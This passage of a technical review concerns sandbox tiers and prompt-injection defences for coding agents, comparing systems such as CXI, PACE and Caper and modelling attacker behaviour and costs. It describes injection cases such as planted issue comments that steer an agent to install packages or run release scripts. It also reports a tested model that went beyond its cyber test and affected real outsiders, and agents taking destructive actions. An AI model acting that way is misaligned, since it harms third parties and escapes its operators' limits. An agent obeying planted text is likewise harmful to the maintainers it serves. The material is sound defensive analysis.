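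CXI therefore authorises the effect of such text rather than its wording. For a patch, the validator records the starting version of the project, the files that would change, and their contents before and after. The same patch applied to a different version has a different effect, so it needs new authorisation.

### The install command under CXI

Suppose the harness in the failing-test example used CXI. If neither the maintainer's request nor the policy allowed the agent to install anything, the gate would block the install command from the comment, even if the package were harmless.

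Now suppose the policy allowed one installation from the maintainer's list of eight approved packages. The gate would separate the command into an operation, a package, a version and a registry, which is the service that supplies the package. The comment could influence only which listed package was installed, so it could not substitute a registry that the attacker controls.

A validator would then check what the installation would change, including any install hook. CXI's patch validator already rejects patches that add install hooks, and an installation validator could do the same. The permission would end after the installation, so another comment could not trigger a second installation.

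The basic label-tracking loop would mark this command as untrusted even if it named an approved package, whereas CXI could let it run. But checking the installation does not reveal everything the package will do later. A package with no install hook could still contain malicious code that runs when the project's tests load it.

### Four hundred coding tasks

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding episodes, each in a software repository:

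| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| Parsed, but the effect had no authorisation | 61 |
| Authorised and run, but failed the task | 35 |

The agent completed 58% of the tasks. The gate refused 61 of the 327 proposals that the software could parse (19%), and some of those 61 may have been good patches that the validator did not recognise.

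The test recorded no escapes, meaning that no action ran without authority for its fields, its effect and its execution. The gate exists to prevent such actions, so the result is good evidence that the software enforced its rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules were right. If a validator approved a patch containing a backdoor and the tool applied that exact patch, this would not count as an escape. CXI does not check whether an effect is desirable, so that is left entirely to the validators and the people who write them.

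Writing the rules is also a lot of work. The policies in the evaluation covered 24 tools or other destinations, with 149 fields to classify. An initial audit found 18 problems, including approvals written in ordinary language and unmarked data that could carry effects. Java and .NET administrators faced a similar burden, and most avoided it. CXI also can't protect a route that bypasses the gate, such as a helper program that writes files directly.

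In a separate set of 20 attacks, a simplified system that tracked only the sources of arguments stopped 12, while CXI stopped all 20. Both allowed all six legitimate actions. Tracking only sources can therefore miss attacks that CXI's other checks catch, but the attacks were built to expose such gaps, and the results don't measure how common those gaps are.

### PACE: provenance and effects together

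In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a provenance graph with checks of effects and measured how much each contributed. PACE examines every tool call just before it runs.

The graph records how data has moved between tools, files and other resources. If it contains a path from an untrusted or secret source to an unsafe effect, PACE proposes to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. The effect checks identify what the call would do, such as which resource it would change and whether the change would last, and compare this with the capabilities that ordinary software has derived from the user's request. The model's output cannot add to those capabilities.

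The graph is very cautious. On one benchmark, AgentDyn, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the effect checks can overrule a block that the graph proposes. The researchers also define a stricter version and prove that it leaves no path in the graph from a protected source to an unsafe effect. That guarantee doesn't cover calls that the tested version restores after a block.

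They ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them and tied for lowest in 14. In the other three, at least one rival defence stopped slightly more attacks but let the agent complete much less of its work. Across the full benchmarks, PACE lowered utility, a measure of how well the agent does its ordinary work, by at most three percentage points compared with no defence.

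To find out which part produced the effect, the researchers switched the parts on and off over 1,167 matched cases, using Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives results for two of the benchmarks.

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Provenance graph alone | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
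| Effect checks alone | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The graph alone stopped the attacks but also nearly all the useful work. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to the effect checks. A third component, which adapts decisions at the point of execution, mainly prevents needless refusals. On the MCPTox benchmark, adding it cut the refusal rate from 99.3% with effect checks alone to 1.6%.

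PACE lost no more than three points of utility on the full benchmarks, but it halved utility in the smaller AgentDyn sample, which is a reason to be careful with the three-point limit. The comparison also used one model and a single run.

Effect checks are weakest when the attacker wants something the request already permits. AgentDojo has 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. In 375, the attacker's action fell outside the permissions that PACE derived from the request. In the other 254, or 40%, the permissions covered the action, so only PACE's other checks could stop it. In a separate test, an attacker that kept adapting its text succeeded on 21 of 30 goals against an undefended agent and on none against PACE, but all 30 goals came from the group where the action fell outside the permissions.

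Coding requests probably make this problem worse, because they are hard to turn into narrow permissions. Fixing a failing test might require changes to almost any file in the project, and one of those changes could contain an attacker's backdoor.

### Why vetted code still needs checks

Isolation tiers based on origin usually give more freedom to code that someone has reviewed. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about when a review can justify that extra freedom.

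Their example is a skill for sending email. Its code sends whatever text the model supplies, and the skill's written instructions tell the model what to supply. The safe version tells it to use a fixed template, while the malicious version tells it to copy a password from its context. The code is identical, so a reviewer who inspects only the code reaches the same verdict on both.

Let *E*(*K*) be the evidence from reviewing version *K*, and let *g* be the rule that uses this evidence to decide whether to keep the run-time check on outgoing email. If

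*E*(safe) = *E*(leaking),

then *g*(*E*(safe)) = *g*(*E*(leaking)), so both versions get the same decision. Removing the check would let the malicious version leak the password. A sound rule must therefore keep the check on both, even though one of them is safe.

The theorem doesn't apply if the review can tell the two versions apart. A review can also justify removing the check when the code itself determines what leaves the machine, regardless of what secrets the model has seen. A setup script that always requests the same package versions might qualify.

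If a release script accepts a description from the model, the maintainer could review every line and still not know whether the model will pass it ordinary release notes or a secret key. The review would therefore not justify putting the script in a looser tier where the harness leaves network access unchecked.

The theorem concerns the points where data can leave, so a harness could still give reviewed code a lighter tier by running it in a process sandbox instead of a virtual machine, while checking what the code sends. The leak through an approved domain in Anthropic's Cowork is a reason to keep that check.

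### When the effects are hard to predict

A developer can list in advance the few effects of sending an email, but a shell command can start any program, and its text may reveal little about what that program does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears old build files and recompiles a project. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another the build instructions make the same command delete the source code and its history.

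Reading a command more carefully before running it helps, but it doesn't prevent all harm. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that examines a command's structure, the programs it names and the files it would touch. In its main test, the checker wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and took an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command. But when the researchers ran attack commands written by a language model, the rate of actual harm was still 37.3% with the faster, rules-only version in place. They describe the checker as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement.

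Willison objected to Claude Code's auto mode for a related reason when it first appeared. Its default rules allowed installing the Python packages a project lists. If the project doesn't specify exact versions, this familiar step can download a release that an attacker has tampered with. Willison preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to accept it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and records file changes, attempts to connect and reads of sensitive files. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

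The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six other systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Approvers that read only the text blocked commands in the dangerous tasks and their harmless twins alike. Having a model predict a command's effects reduced harm but not mistaken blocks, while observing the effects reduced both.

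This is strong evidence for judging effects, but Caper needs a sandbox to observe them safely. Restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already left the machine, which is why the network stays off. To test the install command from the comment, Caper would have to allow connections to a package registry. Even then, like Kairos, it could miss malicious code that doesn't act until it reaches the maintainer's own computer.

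Systems with formal guarantees have trouble with shell commands too. *FAVA* (2026) uses a logic solver to check actions against a graph of permissions, but it treats running a shell command as one broad kind of action and does not trace the operations inside it. CXI authorises a shell command by fixing its arguments, settings and folder, along with limits on the files, network and processes it can use. Those limits amount to a sandbox. For a test script the model has just written, there may be no validator that can work out the exact effect, in which case the gate can authorise only what the script can reach.

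Someone still has to choose those limits, and provenance can help. If the harness can't predict what the model's scripts will do, there is reason to give scripts written after the agent opened the public issue less access to secrets and the network.

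## When do tiers by origin beat one strong sandbox for everything?

Most scripts an agent writes after reading a public issue are harmless, and some need the network, so removing network access from all of them would break some useful ones. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how often code of each origin does harm, how much worse that harm would be in a loose tier than in a tight one, and how much useful work the tight tier would block.

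### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. An attack normally counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average on coding tasks was 2.51%. Even Opus 4.5 was hijacked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

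In one way, these figures are too low for choosing a sandbox, because a harmful command does its damage whether or not the model mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. But the figures are also inflated, because the attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on this kind of attack.

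Those models date from 2025, and later ones have mostly done better. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, Anthropic reports that attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. In another Gray Swan test, reported by The Decoder, attackers with 15 tries beat Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8% and Opus 5 in 2.0%. Digital Applied (2026) quotes coding results from Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. With 200 attempts at each scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

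The newest models look less secure on PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (±4.0) |

PromptArmor is a security company and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against frontier models, so it had reason to pick attacks that work. Fable 5.2's rate here is more than twenty times Fable 5's rate on coding tasks. The two models are closely related, so most of that gap probably comes from the tasks and the attacks. An operator who needs an estimate should use the test that most resembles their own agent, and should expect the result to be several times too high or too low.

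### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes harm that did not come from a planted attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

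The task came from the operator, so a scheme that loosened the sandbox for trusted instructions would have loosened it here. The 21% rate is weak evidence about everyday work, because the task was to break into things. But cutting off the internet would have kept the model away from outsiders' systems even if nobody knew why it was trying to reach them, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

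More ordinary mistakes seem to be getting rarer. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model took destructive actions in 0.8% of Anthropic's tests, down from 25% two generations earlier. Claude Code's auto mode adds a further check that Anthropic says catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before it takes effect, which still leaves about one case in six.

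Models also write insecure code. Endor Labs asked Fable 5, running in Claude Code, to fix vulnerabilities in real software without breaking it. Its code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0%. This is a serious problem for anyone who ships the code, but it matters little to the choice of tier. A flawed login page does no harm while the agent tests it, only after release, when it runs outside the sandbox. A tighter tier wouldn't prevent that harm.

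Invented package names are different because the danger comes during the task. Models sometimes try to install packages that don't exist, and an attacker who knows which names they tend to invent can register one. A model that later invents that name will install the attacker's code, even though it wrote the install command without reading anything from the attacker.

So the chance of harm doesn't rise steadily from the operator's code to the model's to the attacker's. An attack differs from a mistake more clearly in that the attacker chooses what to harm. A mistake might delete a branch that the maintainer can restore from another copy, while an attacker targets the publishing key.

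### The break-even rule

Suppose a harness can run a command in either a tight tier or a loose one. Let *s* be what the loose tier saves on that run, counting both computing costs and the value of any work the tight tier would have blocked. Let Δ*L* be the extra loss if a harmful run takes place in the loose tier instead of the tight one, and let *q* be the chance that a run placed in the loose tier does harm. The loose tier pays only if

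*s* > *q* × Δ*L*,

which is the same as *q* < *s* / Δ*L*. The extra loss includes only harm that the tight tier would have prevented. If both tiers allow uploads to the same approved domain, theft through that domain adds nothing to it.

Some invented numbers show how much the limit on *q* depends on *s*. Suppose the extra loss is $50,000, perhaps because the loose tier holds a publishing key. If the loose tier saves only $0.01 of computing, *q* has to be below 2 in 10 million. If it allows $5 worth of work that the tight tier would have blocked, *q* only has to be below 1 in 10,000.

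Now suppose that one run in 1,000 encounters planted text, and that the text succeeds one time in 1,000, which is about Opus 4.7's rate for a single attempt. Then *q* is 1 in a million and the expected loss is $0.05 per run, which is five times the computing saving but only a hundredth of the value of the unblocked work. At that risk, a loose tier is easily justified if it unblocks work, but not if it only saves time. Since the faster sandboxes save seconds at most, the argument for tiers depends mainly on blocked work.

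(One run in 1,000 is probably too high for most projects, given how few hidden attacks Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. A well-known project with a public agent would see more than its share.)

The scheme also costs money to run, because someone has to write the rules, fix the labels and investigate the refusals. If an operator has 100,000 runs a year and the tight tier would block useful work in 2,000 of them, the loose tier gains at most 2,000 × $4.95, or $9,900, which would pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time.

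### When an origin label changes the decision

The rule so far decides whether a loose tier is worth having. For labels to be worth having as well, they must sort runs that should get different answers. Let *q*ₜ be the chance of harm from a run labelled trusted and *q*ᵤ the chance from one labelled untrusted. Sorting by origin helps only if

*q*ₜ < *s* / Δ*L* < *q*ᵤ.

If both chances are below the break-even point, the harness should use the loose tier for everything, and if both are above it, the tight one. With *q*ₜ at 1 in a million, *q*ᵤ at 1 in 1,000 and the same extra loss of $50,000, the result depends on what the loose tier saves:

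| Saving per run | Break-even *q* | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 2 in 10 million | Tight tier for everything |
| $5 | 1 in 10,000 | Tiers by origin |
| $100 | 1 in 500 | Loose tier for everything |

Mistakes by the model narrow the range in which labels help, because they raise both chances. Suppose one run in 20,000 goes wrong without an attacker, at an extra cost of $1,000. The expected loss from mistakes is then $0.05 per run, the same as from injections in the earlier example. Perfect labels could remove only the loss from injections, which is half the total.

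Nobody has good measurements of these chances for real projects, and they would be hard to get. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs with no harmful ones. For a bound of 2 in 10 million, the operator would need about 15 million. Both figures assume that *q* stays the same throughout the runs.

### Attackers move to the loose tier

If attackers find out how the harness sorts code, they will use whichever route leads to the loose tier, and some routes are much easier than others. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests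 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, where few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded but more got through in tools and outside content. An operator who averages success rates over all the routes will underestimate the risk from an attacker who can choose the easiest one.

An attacker can also practise without touching the real target, because the models are available to anyone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten one of the more robust Claude or GPT models, at least half worked on the same model again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

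A success rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore describes someone who posts the first thing they think of. Someone who practises until an attack works, and posts only that one, might do far better. The table continues the earlier example, with the extra loss still at $50,000:

| Attackers' behaviour | Runs that meet planted text | Planted text that works | Expected loss per run | Worth it to save $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
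| As before | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.05 | Yes |
| They concentrate on the loose tier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | Yes |
| They practise first | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | $25 | No |
| They do both | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | $250 | No |

One in two overstates the attacker's chances, since the reruns used exactly the same scenario and a real project will differ from the attacker's copy. But practice only has to raise the success rate to one in ten to eliminate the $5 saving, even if attackers send no more text than before.

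However, switching routes takes the attacker some effort, and how much depends on the label. Anyone can post a comment in a minute, but getting a change merged into a build script takes a plausible contribution, some patience and a maintainer who misses the problem. If *p* is the chance that an attack works through some route, *V* is what the attacker would gain there and *c* is the effort of using that route, an attacker will prefer the route with the largest *pV* − *c*. A loose tier raises *V*, so it attracts attacks unless its label is also hard to obtain. "The operator approved this exact file before the task" is fairly hard to obtain, at least where the operator reads what they approve. "This file was in the repository" is easy, and opening a pull request was enough to give its instruction files the operator's label, even though the request had not been merged.

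### What a wrong label costs

Let *e* be the share of runs in the loose tier that belong in the tight one. The chance of harm in the loose tier becomes

*q* = (1 − *e*) *q*ₜ + *e* *q*ᵤ.

With the same chances of harm as before, 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a loose tier that saves $5 can tolerate an error rate of nearly 10%. This assumes that mislabelled runs are typical untrusted runs, but attackers look for labelling mistakes. If 1 in 100 mislabelled runs does harm, the tolerable error rate falls to about 1%.

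If untrusted text influenced one run in ten and NeuroTaint kept the error rates from its own tests, about 0.8% of the runs in the loose tier would be mislabelled. This is just within the limit, but NeuroTaint has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, and its results come too late to be used for choosing a tier.

The opposite mistake sends a harmless run to the tight tier and loses $5 of work. On these numbers, one harmful run in the loose tier costs $50,000, as much as 10,000 needless refusals, so a harness should tolerate a lot of over-tainting before it starts guessing where code came from. But a developer runs into the refusals every day and may never see the larger loss, which makes it tempting to loosen the rules.

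### The case for one sandbox

A uniform limit, such as keeping the publishing key out of the sandbox, works whatever the cause of the harm, so the operator doesn't have to label code by its origin or estimate how often each cause arises.

Limits like this reduce the loss. Suppose that keeping the keys out of both tiers cuts the extra loss from $50,000 to $500. In the worst row of the table on attackers' behaviour, where attackers concentrate on the loose tier and also practise, the expected loss falls from $250 to $2.50. A loose tier that saves $5 by allowing network access would then save more than it loses, even against those attackers. The operator doesn't need to know where any of the code came from to get this result, and an attacker can't reverse it by rewording a comment.

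Limiting the damage a failure can do is also becoming more important. Anthropic observes that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents get more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

A strong sandbox can also save the operator's attention. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so the agent can run there unattended, without asking for approval at each step. For some operators, the attention saved is worth more than anything they would save with a loose tier.

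### The case for tiers

Some work, such as installing packages or publishing a release, needs access that the uniform limit removes. Wang and Zheng also list model services and documentation servers among the things agents have good reason to contact. A proxy can hold the key outside the sandbox, but it must still allow or refuse each request to use the key, and it can't distinguish a release prompted by a stranger's comment from one the maintainer wanted.

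Strict limits also work only while they are on. With invented numbers, a sandbox that blocks 99% of harmful actions but runs on only 60% of commands stops about 59% of the harm, while one that blocks 80% and runs on 95% of commands stops 76%. People do abandon protections that get in their way, as Java developers did with the Security Manager. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes the same problem in Cursor, an AI code editor that asks users to approve each terminal command. Users tire of clicking and approve commands in batches, so a malicious command can pass in a long queue of edits. This account draws on other people's reports, not on a measurement, but it fits what Anthropic saw among its own users.

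This evidence supports making limits bearable, but it is weaker support for sorting code by origin, because there are other ways to do that. A narrow exception for package servers would probably resolve many complaints about the network, and it doesn't require a record of who influenced which code. Tiers by origin have a real advantage only when the same access is right for one run and wrong for another, and origin distinguishes the two, as with the maintainer's release script.

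### Four policies that avoid tracing every command

Four policies fall between a single sandbox and full provenance tracking. Each gets part of the benefit of tiers and needs less information than a label on every command.

The simplest design is a strong default with named exceptions. Everything runs without keys or network access except a short list of commands that the operator approved in advance, each with the access it needs. Codex's setup phase is a good exception of this kind because it finishes before the agent has read anything and the model can't choose when to run it. Exceptions that the agent can trigger during the task are riskier. If the release script is on the list, a comment the agent reads can still cause it to run the script. The harness should also check that a script exactly matches the approved version, so that the approval doesn't cover an outsider's later edit. The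 maintainer must then approve the script again after every change, and after enough approvals will click through the list without reading it.

A tier that only tightens starts the session with moderate access. When the agent reads outside text, the harness removes the network and any credentials for the rest of the session. The harness has to detect only that outside text has entered the context, which is much easier than tracing which command the text influenced. Sandlock can make this change while a command is running. But Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a command's name to contain hostile code, because the code can rename a tool or write its own version. Here the trigger should be the tool that fetches the issue, since the harness controls it.

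Tightening the sandbox doesn't take back anything the agent already has. A password that the model read before opening the issue is still in its context, and may be in its files too, so the real keys have to stay outside the sandbox from the start. The policy also doesn't protect against a model that goes wrong before it reads any outside text. In bug fixing, the operator ends up with one strong sandbox and a short open period at the beginning, which is still useful for installing packages.

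Tightening access based on labels is safer against forged labels than granting extra access for good ones. When a trusted label grants access, an attacker who forges one gets everything the loosest tier allows. If labels can only remove access, a forged label just preserves what the session started with, so the operator can cap the loss by limiting that starting access.

Separate stages suit tasks that repeat. An operator who sorts issues every hour and publishes a release every night can give each job its own sandbox, put the publishing key only in the release sandbox, and avoid Cline's mistake of letting the two jobs share a cache. Stages suit exploratory work less well, because the agent doesn't know in advance which steps it will need. They also depend on restricting what passes between them to a narrow format.

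Tiers based on possible damage ignore where the code came from. Claude Cowork, for example, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable with deletion turned off. In another example, from Anthropic, a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. In terms of the break-even rule, this policy sorts runs by the extra loss instead of the chance of harm. The extra loss is easier to estimate, because an operator can list the keys and files the code can reach but can only guess what attackers will do. The policy is weak against edits that do their damage later, such as a patch with a backdoor that looks like ordinary low-tier work until someone ships it.

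The four policies would treat the commands in the failing-test example differently:

| Policy | Build script that downloads packages | Install command from the comment | Release script that a comment recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong default with named exceptions | Runs if the operator listed this exact version | Blocked | Blocked, unless the list lets the agent start it |
| Tier that only tightens | Runs before the agent opens the issue | Blocked | Blocked, because the session has lost its access |
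| Separate stages | Runs in the stage that installs packages | Blocked, unless the reading stage can pass the suggestion on | Blocked, because only the release stage has the key |
| Tiers by possible damage | Runs with access to package servers | May run, but without any keys | Waits for a person, whoever suggested it |

Damage tiers are the most permissive with the comment's install command, because any code in that tier can reach package servers. Adding the tightening rule closes this gap, because once the agent has opened the issue, it can install only what the maintainer had already approved. Together, the two policies use origin only to check whether outside text has entered the session, and their other limits apply either way.
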